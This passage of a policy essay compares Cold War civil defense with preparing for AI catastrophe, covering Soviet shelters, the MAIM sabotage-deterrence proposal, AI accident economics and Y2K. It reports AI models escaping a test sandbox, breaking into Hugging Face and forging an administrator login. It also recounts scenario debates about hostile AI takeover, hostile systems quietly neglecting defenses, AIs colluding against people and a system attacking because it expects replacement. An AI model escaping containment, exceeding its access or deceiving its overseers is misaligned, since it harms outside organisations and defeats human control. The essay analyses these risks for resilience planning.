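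He concluded from this that the Soviets had got around the ABM Treaty and destabilized the balance between the two countries. He thought the United States was more likely to make "increasingly costly concessions" to avoid a war than to end up in one. He recommended that the United States build up its own civil defense, which he said could reduce the temptation for Soviet adventures. Meanwhile, American peace activists argued that American shelters were destabilizing. People on both sides tended to find the destabilization argument convincing when it applied to the program they disliked.

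According to Atomic Archive's summary, the CIA reported in July 1978 that the Soviet Union had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders, for 12 to 24 percent of workers at key plants, and for at least 10 to 20 percent of city dwellers. That is far below the Miami estimate, although the CIA counted only shelters that could resist blast and the Miami report may have used a looser standard. American intelligence also gave a much lower cost, estimating that the entire program cost about 400 million rubles in 1976, a fifth of the Miami report's figure for shelter construction alone.

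Officials often said that copying the Soviet program would cost the United States $2 billion a year, compared with the $140 million the federal government was spending. Both figures are in the Carter review, but the comparison exaggerates the Soviet effort because three-quarters of the $2 billion was for personnel, roughly the cost of employing the Soviet staff of more than 100,000 at American wages.

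The CIA agreed with Gouré and Jones that evacuation could greatly reduce Soviet casualties. It estimated that more than 100 million Soviet citizens would be killed or injured in the worst case, but that a few days of evacuation could cut this by more than half, and a week could bring it down to the "low tens of millions". ACDA replied in December 1978 that even after a completely successful evacuation, the United States could kill 70 to 85 million people if it aimed its reserve weapons at the evacuees and exploded its weapons at ground level. Boeing had estimated that full evacuation with hasty shelters would limit deaths to about 2 percent of the population, or roughly 5 million people.

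Most of this difference comes from assumptions about what each government would do, which measurements of shelters could not settle. Boeing assumed that the evacuation would work and that the United States would not target the evacuees. ACDA assumed that the United States would target them, and that one-third to two-thirds of them would have little protection from fallout.

Weinstein, writing for the Army War College, gave practical reasons to doubt the Soviet plans. The Soviet Union had never practiced a full evacuation of a major city, and it had few paved roads and mostly single-track railways. The plans called for about 17 million people to walk 30 miles and then dig shelters, in a country where the ground is frozen for much of the year. Ordering an evacuation would also have removed any hope of surprise, because it would have put American forces on alert, making more of them likely to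 survive a first strike.

A country cannot take three days to empty its cities and still surprise anyone, which is a good answer to the fear of a planned Soviet attack. But such an evacuation makes a crisis more dangerous. If the Soviets had begun to evacuate out of fear and the Americans had gone on alert in response, each side would have seen the other taking the steps expected before a war.

The assured destruction standard of the 1960s also suggests that the alarm was overdone. The Carter review expected that a nuclear war in the mid-1980s would immediately kill 25 to 55 million Soviets if they evacuated, at or below the 55 million deaths that McNamara's Pentagon had thought sufficient to deter. But it also expected damage to 70 to 90 percent of targeted Soviet industry, which meets the standard's requirement for industrial damage. Even after a perfect evacuation, Soviet leaders would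 have had a ruined economy and many survivors to feed.

### Whether either side behaved differently

The alarm led to some changes in US policy. Carter's Presidential Directive 41, signed in September 1978, committed the country to planning for crisis relocation. A later memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1977–1980* says the directive revived the view that defenses are part of the strategic balance, "even if only a small part". According to Huntington, most of the agencies involved wanted roughly the same share of leaders, people and industry to survive in the United States as in the Soviet Union. Relocation planning expanded, but Congress refused much of the money and many towns refused to take part.

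There is much less evidence that Soviet shelters drove the American weapons buildup. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes the new MX and Trident II missiles, and eventually Reagan's missile defense program, to fear that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos. Nitze and Jones worried about the Soviet missiles and shelters together, so the shelters may have added to the fear. But the Soviet missiles alone would probably have been enough to drive the buildup, since they threatened American forces directly.

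In 1978, the CIA did not believe that civil defenses would embolden the Soviets to run a higher risk of nuclear attack. Interviews that an American defense contractor conducted with former Soviet officials and officers after the Cold War support this view. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* summarizes the results. A 1968 Defense Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. Official ideology held that the country could survive one, but no one in the leadership believed it.

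Retired officials have reasons to remember themselves as sensible, and some were speaking years after the events. But they refer to specific studies from the time, and their account fits what happened to the program. Soviet leaders became more skeptical of civil defense through the 1980s, especially after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and turned the program into an organization for peacetime emergencies.

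Soviet leaders employed more than 100,000 people to run civil defense, even if they did not believe in it. The CIA listed several motives, including a long tradition of defending the homeland and a wish to convince enemies that they could not defeat the Soviet Union. Drawing on American, Russian and Ukrainian archives, Geist (2019) finds in *Armageddon Insurance* that each superpower's program reflected that country's culture and blind spots. A rival can learn little about war plans from a program that continues for domestic reasons, though the rival may not know this.

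The Soviet case therefore gives the destabilization argument little support, but does not refute it. Soviet leaders may have stayed cautious because they thought their protection was poor. Better shelters might have made them bolder, but neither superpower ever had enough protection to test this. Neither emptied its cities during a crisis, so the most dangerous step in the argument is also untested. The evidence mainly lacks a record of leaders discussing how many of their people would survive while deciding whether to run a risk. The Carter review lists the claim that civil defense had never influenced such decisions, but only as an assumption made by people who thought civil defense was unimportant.

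Israel's decision to join an attack on Iran in February 2026 is weak evidence from conventional war that protection makes conflict more likely. Israel had suffered few deaths in the previous year's missile war, and its leaders' hope of another low toll probably played some part in the decision. But they had other reasons to attack, and nobody can tell what they would have done with less protection.

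### Sabotage as a deterrent in AI

The same argument reappears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan for managing competition over AI. Its main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had such a system, it might be able to dominate all the others. If it lost control of the system, everyone could be in danger. Its rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project before it was finished.

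Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. States deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with training data. If that failed, they could openly hack a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant, and then bomb the data center. The last step would be a wider conflict, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

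The plan depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the ABM Treaty and recommend formal understandings not to fortify data centers. They think fortification would mostly fail. Burying a data center could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data center would also be hard to cool and expand, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. But they warn that even rumors of such a project could frighten a rival.

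The RAND strategist Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects is not credible. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would know when to attack, because there is no obvious threshold and intelligence about the other's progress would be unreliable. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, so a misjudgment could start a war.

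He also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then rested on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, because the other's weapons would survive it. Under MAIM, each side has to keep a first strike ready. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that sabotaging a training run is a much smaller act than a nuclear attack, but that is true only of the early covert steps, not of a missile strike on a data center in Texas.

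Mazarr's alternative has four parts. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, gather better intelligence about AI progress and accidents, and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. The fourth part, which he considers the most important, is resilience, which includes protected infrastructure, much stronger cybersecurity, public training, and practice at operating when systems have failed.

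Mazarr bases this proposal on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. In that case, the main dangers would be a series of separate attacks and accidents, like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and sabotaging a rival's laboratory would do little to prevent them. If AI speeds up AI research enough for one country to pull far ahead within months, a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep. He acknowledges that leaders who merely believed this was happening might act on that belief.

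### Data centers and hospitals

Mazarr's resilience program includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities to prevent preemptive strikes against them. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to renounce these same measures. Mazarr groups them with disaster recovery, but the two affect a rival very differently.

A protective measure is more likely to lead to conflict if it weakens a threat that a rival relies on for its own safety. Missile defense weakens such a threat, because the Soviet Union relied on its ability to retaliate. Hardening a data center does too, if the rival relies on sabotage to stop a dangerous AI project. Offline backups at an American hospital do not, because being able to shut down the hospital wouldn't protect China from American superintelligence.

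| Measure | Main danger it reduces | Effect on a rival's threat to sabotage AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Buried or hardened data centers | Physical attack on AI facilities | Weakens it directly |
| Hidden or dispersed AI computing | Spying and physical attack | Weakens it directly |
| Stronger security at AI developers | Theft and tampering by criminals or states | Weakens the covert forms |
| Protected power grid | Blackouts from any cause | Small, except at plants that supply data centers |
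| Offline backups and generators in hospitals | Cyberattacks and power failures | None |

Security at AI developers is the difficult case. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect their models from terrorists, but they also want states to be able to spy on AI projects and sabotage them. They say one unpatched flaw in a messaging program or phone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A company that fixes such flaws keeps out both criminals and Chinese intelligence. It should still fix them because there are so many attackers, and governments that want to reassure each other can use inspections, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend.

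Whether hardening a data center makes war more likely seems to depend on what the data center is for. Mazarr in effect compares a hardened data center to a missile silo, which removes the temptation to strike because a strike would fail. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to a missile defense, which lets its owner threaten others safely. Their comparison seems better for a project that could give one country lasting dominance, because a rival fears what will happen if the project is finished. Mazarr's seems better for the ordinary data centers that run businesses and public services, because protecting them threatens nobody and their loss would hurt millions of people.

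Hardening also takes years, during which the rival knows that its chance to act is disappearing. An evacuation in progress creates the same problem over a shorter period. A hardened data center saves few lives directly, so in the break-even condition it may increase r while adding very little to s. Hospital backups add to s, and it is hard to see how they could increase r.

### Resilience as an excuse for risk

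Protection could also make a country's own leaders careless, whatever its rivals do. The Carter review describes one group of analysts who argued that civil defense gave policymakers the illusion that they could limit the destruction of a nuclear war, and so encouraged them to take greater risks. The review added that exaggerated claims for civil defense might do more harm than the program itself.

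The review does not name these analysts. Of the agencies, ACDA came closest to their view, arguing that any protection would be minor compared with the total destruction. Huntington disagreed, writing that everyone was guessing about the destruction, so modest protection that might work was better than none. He answered the familiar claim that survivors would envy the dead by saying that this was for the survivors to decide. He was right that uncertainty is a reason to prepare, but leaders might still trust the preparations too much.

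Road safety provides better evidence. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drive more dangerously and cancel out the benefit. Later work has mostly been less pessimistic. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, for example, found in 2003 that wider use of seat belts reduced deaths, with no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. If leaders behave like drivers, most of the benefit of resilience should remain. But drivers risk their own lives, whereas an AI company that releases a dangerous model mostly puts other people at risk. If hospitals and banks pay for their own backups, an accident does less damage and the company responsible may owe less compensation, which gives it slightly less reason to be careful.

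The break-even condition applies here too. If resilience cuts the damage from AI accidents by a third and companies respond by taking 50 percent more risk, the public has paid for backups that leave it no safer.

For AI, this worry is still theoretical, since no well-documented case shows a company or government accepting a more dangerous system because society had become better at coping with accidents. Mazarr evidently does not see resilience as a substitute for caution, since his program includes work on controlling AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason to expect recklessness. They fear that competition could lead officials to accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival. Officials under that much pressure would probably take the risk whether or not society had prepared with measures such as backup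 generators, though they might cite those measures in public.

The most likely mistake is to let protection against one kind of disaster create confidence about another. Good backups can greatly reduce the harm from a cyberattack, but they would do nothing against an AI system able to kill everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Better shelters would not have justified accepting a higher chance, because no shelter would have helped if the atmosphere had caught fire.

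## How preparing for AI catastrophe differs from preparing for nuclear attack

Cold War planners agreed that the attacker would be the other superpower and that its weapons would kill people by blast, fire and radiation. People preparing for AI catastrophe face several different threats and know less about how the worst of them would unfold. But they can already observe small versions of some of these threats, which nobody could do with nuclear war.

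### The two threats compared

| | Nuclear attack in the Cold War | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes it | A rival government, by decision or mistake | A state, a criminal, an accident or an AI system acting on its own |
| Warning time | About half an hour for missiles, perhaps after days of crisis | Anything from none to years |
| Where the damage falls | Near the targets and downwind of them | Wherever people use the same software or catch the same disease |
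| Smaller events first | None after 1945 | Many |
| How fast the threat grows | A new kind of weapon every several years | More capable models every few months |
| Whether the technology also aids defense | Hardly at all | Yes, though it aids attackers too |

People can often survive an AI emergency without knowing its cause, but they may need to know the cause to end it. A power company can end a blackout caused by a storm by clearing trees and mending wires. Jackson points out that ending one caused by an AI agent may mean finding the program and shutting it down, possibly in a data center that also runs many other customers' programs. He thinks operators and emergency managers may be unable to work out what to switch off in time unless they have prepared for this. Firefighters can cut the power to a burning building, but it is much less clear who may legally cut off a data center on suspicion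 that it is running the program.

A warning siren would be little use against many AI failures. Some could be over before anyone reacted, for example if thousands of agents responded to one another within fractions of a second, so protection against them has to be automatic or already in place. Others could take years. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a "slow capture" in which people depend on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control. Protecting against slow failures requires someone to declare an emergency while everything still seems to work.

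Distance protected many people from nuclear weapons, but it does little against faulty software. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Jackson uses the incident to show how one firm's mistake can spread through its customers. This shared risk also weakens the incentive to prepare. A fallout shelter protects a family even if the neighbors have none, whereas a company that secures its own network can still suffer when a careless supplier fails. After the September 11 attacks, researchers worried that firms would invest too little in protection for this reason. A rule that binds everyone, like the Swiss shelter law, is one way to address the problem.

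AI is advancing too fast for some of the slower remedies to work. In April 2026, the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve met urgently with bank chiefs because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. By September, according to Franco's essay in Small Wars Journal, companies were using Chinese models with similar abilities that people could run and modify on their own computers. A building rule that protects 30 percent of the population after 20 years would be far too slow against abilities that spread within months. But some defenses can also spread quickly, because a software company can send a repair to all its customers overnight.

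AI can also help find the flaws that need repairing. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw. They add that the same tools help attackers find flaws and that, according to one study, attackers already have the advantage in biology. AI therefore has to help defenders more, or sooner, than it helps attackers.

### Accidents short of catastrophe

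Jackson argues that AI is more likely to make damaging accidents a normal part of life than to bring extinction or extraordinary wealth, the outcomes that much of the debate focuses on. He describes four versions of this future. In the mildest, accidents are mostly small and hurt only the firm that caused them, which is roughly what has happened so far. In the second, accidents are frequent or large enough to cancel much of the benefit of AI. In the third, they do slightly more harm than AI does good, and the damage spreads through whole industries and countries. The fourth is close to a global catastrophe.

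Resilience becomes more valuable with each step, because more of the damage comes from other people's accidents. A company can avoid its own mistakes by using AI carefully, or not at all, but this does not protect it if someone else's AI agent brings down the power grid.

Jackson has good evidence that accidents will continue. He cites cases of agents deleting companies' code and leaking sensitive information, and a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. He has weaker evidence that accidents will become much more destructive. The incidents so far have done fairly little damage, so he relies mainly on Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems.

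Accidents in the middle range could justify a lot of preparation. Suppose accidents costing $10 million happen 100 times a year, and that accidents ten times as costly are always ten times as rare. There would then be ten $100 million accidents a year, one $1 billion accident a year, and one $10 billion accident a decade. Each size would cost an average of $1 billion a year. Backups that halved the damage from the three smaller sizes would save $1.5 billion a year, even if the $10 billion accident never happened.

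If large accidents are more common than this pattern implies, most of the expected damage would instead come from a few enormous events, as it does with wars and epidemics. Planners would again have to justify spending by pointing to a disaster that may never happen. Nobody yet knows which pattern AI accidents will follow.

### The containment failures of 2026

Several accidents in 2026 happened while organizations were testing how well AI models could hack. In the best-documented one, OpenAI gave a set of hacking problems to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, after weakening the safeguards that normally stop its models from writing attack code. The models were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but they broke out onto the internet. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, on July 11 they entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company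 that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached the database that held the test's answers.

Hugging Face shut them out two days later. It announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on July 21 that the intruders were its own models. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI later found that the models had affected more outside organizations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

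Warning signs appeared before the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings. It also reports OpenAI's finding that training may have reinforced some of the behavior behind the break-in. In a separate test, another internal model used signing keys left over from earlier agents' activity to create a new administrator login. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also discusses difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop.

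OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Franco reports that Anthropic found three cases of its models reaching the internet from a test environment and entering an outside organization's systems without permission. Meta, the company Frontier Security and the UK AI Security Institute also reported possible cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake.

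The Hugging Face break-in, which some observers called the first real case of loss of control, does not meet the definition used here, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. But it supports Jackson's claim that a defender can often cope without knowing who is attacking. Hugging Face ended the intrusion eight days before OpenAI identified the source. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that the company used AI to do so, running a Chinese model on its own machines. A small water company would probably have found this harder than an AI company did.

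Planners can learn far more from incidents like these than from a record with no events. If 20 similar break-ins happened in a year, the underlying rate would very probably be between 12 and 31 a year. By contrast, 77 years without nuclear war are compatible with a yearly risk anywhere from almost zero to 4 percent. Researchers can also replay an AI incident and change one condition at a time, which nobody could do with a war.

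However, the number of known incidents depends on who looks for them. Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's announcement. New models also behave differently from old ones, so last year's rate may be a poor guide to next year's. And experience of small events can mislead people about large ones. British planners scaled up casualty figures from the raids of 1917 and 1918 to estimate deaths in a major air war, and predicted about ten times too many. Forecasts for AI could instead be too low, since a more capable model might do kinds of damage that no earlier one could.

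### The case for putting prevention first

Some researchers think the focus on resilience is misplaced. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks human extinction from AI could be more likely than not, and writes that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". A generator and a month of food would not help a household if an AI system killed everyone. Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems.

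The argument is strong even for someone who thinks extinction is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster that would kill ten million people, and spending $1 billion on resilience would save a tenth of them. The expected saving is 10,000 lives. Because extinction would kill 8 billion people, spending the same money on prevention would save more lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800,000. Counting future generations would favor prevention even more.

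But nobody can measure a change of one in 800,000, so a government cannot use this calculation to divide its budget. The two kinds of spending also compete less than the calculation implies. A ban mainly needs agreement between governments, and canceling a hospital's backup generator would not make that agreement more likely. Krueger's argument does show that resilience cannot replace prevention, but it is a good reason to neglect resilience only if preparing for lesser disasters takes attention or political support away from preventing extinction.

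The objection also assumes that no preparation could stop AI from causing human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this assumption needs its own evidence. People live in many places and in very different conditions, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, adapt and recover would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster does not show that they would. Stockpiles would not help much with another outcome the paper describes, in which people survive and may even prosper but permanently lose any influence over their future.

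### Whether people could regain control

Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, starts from the definition of loss of control, which covers both cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and cases where it would be "impossible". He agrees that a response plan is useless once control is impossible to regain, but argues that preparation can move some cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

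Defenses against AI could rely on physical and mathematical limits, so that people don't have to outwit a system more intelligent than they are. For example, manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renews their authorization. Power plants could have physical shutdown switches that no one can override through a network.

Gruetzemacher also thinks stockpiles could help prevent extinction. Stopping a hostile AI might require leaders to shut down communications or electricity across a whole country, and they would be more willing to do this if they knew people would still have food and medicine. Kahn argued that protecting civilians makes a government's threats more believable, and Gruetzemacher likewise thinks it might deter an AI system from trying to take over. Deterrence would work only on a system that weighs risks and has something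 to lose by failing. He acknowledges that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon might try anyway.

Safeguards against a far more intelligent AI system can work only if there are limits the system cannot get around and people build the safeguards before they need them. Both are doubtful. Gruetzemacher says planners would need a complete list of the conditions on which human control depends, but he offers only examples. A system could also persuade someone to turn off a safeguard. Many of the measures would achieve little unless most countries adopted them.

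*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, prompted a related dispute. In one of its two endings, an AI system kills almost everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the attacker astonishing new technology while everyone else's defenses stay much the same. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold, immediate detection of infections 3-fold, and stronger immune defenses 1.5-fold. Together they would cut it 18-fold, which he thinks would stop even measles.

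Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI system already in a powerful position from attacking, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a war easily. He also states three conditions: the hostile system must not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, be able to hack everyone's defenses at once, or control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

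Kokotajlo (2025) points out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that, in his scenario, the only AI systems capable of developing these defenses are hostile, yet trusted by the companies and governments that use them. These systems could fund impressive defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. He agrees that a friendly AI of similar ability could prepare countermeasures in time, but thinks a six-month lead for the hostile AI would probably be too much to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, although he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

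Tom Davidson, a researcher who replied to Kokotajlo, was more optimistic. He argued that building the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years, which makes a six-month lead less important. He also suggested that employees could ask human experts for the most promising defenses and compare their list with the AI's, since a strange omission from the AI's list would be suspicious. Lukas Finnveden, who also replied, worried that several hostile AI systems might cooperate against people and divide what they gained. Davidson thought one of them might instead make a deal with people and expose the others.

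Buterin therefore has to assume that at least one trustworthy AI remains nearly as capable as the leading one, and that people install the defenses before an attack. Kokotajlo has to assume that the leading systems are hostile, that their owners trust them, and that no trustworthy AI is capable enough to help. The rapid spread of advanced hacking ability in 2026 suggests that rival developers can stay close to the leader, at least for now. It does not show that any of their models would be trustworthy, or that the gap would stay small once AI did most AI research.

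The history of civil defense supports Kokotajlo more than Buterin on whether people would build the defenses in time. Congress had evidence that fallout shelters could save millions of lives and still didn't pay for them. Buterin's air filters and detectors would face the same problem, even if they worked as well as he hopes.

### How prepared societies are

Bengio and colleagues call current efforts at AI resilience "uneven and largely untested". Most of the measures they list come from experience with other dangers, and some, such as methods for detecting AI-generated content, are still at an early stage. They also explain that societies tend to spend too little on resilience because its benefits are so widely shared that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it.

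Some funders have begun to commit money to AI resilience. The UK AI Security Institute offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting social systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to a group of causes, of which technical work on AI resilience is only one.

Preparing each part of society separately can also leave gaps between the parts. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

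*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how prepared a whole country is. It assesses vulnerability (the conditions that make a society easier to harm), coping capacity (what it can do straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (its longer-term efforts to reduce the danger). For a biological attack, the indicators include population health, medicine stocks and the screening of orders for genetic material.

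They tested the method on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. It pointed to specific weaknesses, including medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. They did not attempt an overall score in this exploratory trial. Without a standard for how much preparation is enough, or scores for other countries, they found it hard to say whether Australia's results were adequate. They also found no cybersecurity index with enough detail. For biological threats they used the Global Health Security Index, which had ranked the United States first in 2019. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans, so a high score does not guarantee a good response.

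In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) have since adapted the method to companies that supply AI agents and applied it to Microsoft's public documents. Such documents can show that a company offers its customers a monitoring tool or an emergency contact, but not whether either works in an emergency, just as a national count of Ukrainian shelters could not show which had locked doors.

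### Six questions for judging a measure

Nobody can yet score a whole society's preparedness, so it makes more sense to examine one measure at a time. The history of civil defense suggests six questions to ask about each. A measure can do badly on one question and still be worth buying. Swiss shelters, for example, arguably are, though they have few important uses in peacetime.

1. Is the measure useful if only partly built? By official calculations, sheltering the first 40 percent of Americans would have brought almost half the benefit of sheltering everyone. A half-finished evacuation could leave families on the road under fallout.

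2. Is it useful if the catastrophe never comes? American towns kept their air raid sirens because they also warned of tornadoes. Fallout shelters had few everyday uses, and their supplies decayed with little protest.

3. Does it work without most people having to believe in it or act? Very few American families bought shelters in 1961, whereas most Swiss families got one with their building. Even under Russian attack, Ukrainians responded less and less to air alerts within months.

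4. Can it keep pace with the threat at a bearable cost? Hydrogen bombs and missiles overtook the American plans of the early 1950s for blast shelters and evacuation. Fallout shelters did better, because a wall went on stopping the same share of radiation and the Soviet Union could not have canceled their benefit cheaply. This question is harder for AI, because the threat can change within months.

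5. Has anyone tested it, with a measurable result? British officials spent years planning around a casualty rate per ton of bombs that turned out to be far too high. FEMA planned to empty America's largest cities without ever rehearsing it. AI planners have less excuse, since they can test many defenses against real models.

6. Does it avoid provoking rivals or licensing greater risk? President Carter's evacuation plan might have halved the immediate American deaths in a nuclear war, but it could also have frightened the Soviet Union into attacking first or aiming at the evacuees.

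## Repairing software and keeping infrastructure running

In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Y2K bug to prevent a computer failure that had never happened before. This effort is the closest precedent for defending infrastructure against AI-enabled cyberattack. The repairs were tested because the bug was due to take effect on a known date, whereas American fallout shelters were never tested by a nuclear attack.

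### The year 2000 repair

Computer memory cost about $1 per byte in the early 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of a year. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that they expected owners to replace the programs long before 2000. Many owners never replaced them. To work out the age of someone born in 1960, such a program subtracts 60 from the last two digits of the current year. In 1999 it gets 99 − 60 = 39, but in 2000 it gets 0 − 60 = −60. It may then reject a pension claim, print nonsense or stop. Well before 2000, engineers had found such faults in medical devices, runway lighting, and control systems for water and electricity.

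Programmers had to search old code for every calculation that used a date, and cost estimates rose as they searched. AT&T's went from $300 million to $900 million, and McDonald's went from $8 million to $30 million. The United States spent about $100 billion, roughly 1 percent of one year's GDP. Nextgov's *World spent $200 billion on Y2K fixes, U.S. says* (1999) reported that John Koskinen, who led the federal effort, put the world total at $200 billion. Slate cites estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion.

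Some Y2K forecasts were alarming. In 1998 a Senate panel reported that power failures could hit up to 40 percent of the country, and the economist Ed Yardeni put the risk of a global recession at 40 percent, according to Retro Report. The failures were small. A system that processed spy satellite images broke down, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and Medicare payments arrived late in some states. Deseret News also lists problems with 911 lines in some cities. Companies probably hid other failures. News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* quotes a researcher who knew of a large telecommunications company that had 100 date errors in the first week of January.

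People who had worked on the Y2K repairs said the work had prevented a disaster, and Martyn Thomas (2017), a British software engineer, still argued this 17 years later. In Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000), Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the problem, argued that heavy private spending was independent proof, because companies' boards would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. This is decent evidence that the fault was real, but weak evidence that the amount spent was right. Directors were reading the same forecasts as everyone else, and shareholders would have forgiven overspending far more readily than a shutdown. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) noted that the subcommittee didn't really know whether some federal money had been wasted and probably wouldn't investigate.

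Skeptics point to countries that seemed to have done much less. In September 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. No such breakdowns followed. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, the committee called this "somewhat surprising" and said one possible reason was that it had lacked good information about how much other countries depended on computers and how well they had prepared.

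The comparison is weaker evidence against the American repairs than it looks. The United States had about a quarter of the world's computers and, on Koskinen's figures, spent three times as much per computer as the rest of the world. But if the true world total was $500 billion, it spent about a quarter less per computer than everyone else, and the premise that other countries did little is wrong, at least on average. Countries that started late could also install software that American companies had already repaired, and power stations that depended less on computers had less to fix. Calm in Russia doesn't show that American banks could have skipped the work, but it does suggest that the last part of the American spending, on checking minor systems, achieved very little.

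Repairing the year 2000 fault was much easier than defending against cyberattack. The fault was one kind of error with a fixed deadline, engineers could test a repair by setting a clock forward, and no attacker was searching for the computers they had missed. In January 2000, witnesses told Horn's subcommittee that government computers needed a similar effort against security threats, but there was no deadline to force anyone to start.

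### From flaw to repair

Many software flaws are simple mistakes. OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, contained code that copied text of any length into a space meant for 32 bytes. Longer text spills into neighboring memory, where it can crash the program or, in the worst cases, let an attacker run their own commands. An AI model looks for such mistakes by reading the code, guessing where a check is missing, writing an input that should trigger the error, and running the program to see whether it fails. It can repeat this across thousands of files.

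Finding a software flaw now often takes less time than getting it fixed. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who may be volunteers. The maintainers have to write and release a repair that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it. By convention, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a repair is released, whichever comes first, to give maintainers and users time to do this.

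Attackers can also use a newly released repair to find the flaw it fixes, by comparing the old code with the new. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers took about two months on average to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days by 2023. A company that installs repairs once a month was usually safe when attackers took two months, but when they take five days, it can be exposed for more than three weeks.

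Much of the harm from cyberattacks comes from flaws that already have a fix. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. AI agents may make unpatched machines even easier targets. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an experiment in which one AI model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress in breaking into a system.

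Power and water companies have good reasons to update software slowly. They can't restart a control system whenever they like, some of their equipment is decades old, and a bad update can do as much damage as an attack, as the CrowdStrike failure showed. They can reduce the risk by updating a few machines first and the rest a day later, but this still takes longer than some attackers need. The research priorities in the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) include ways to repair flaws in critical infrastructure faster.

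### Project Glasswing

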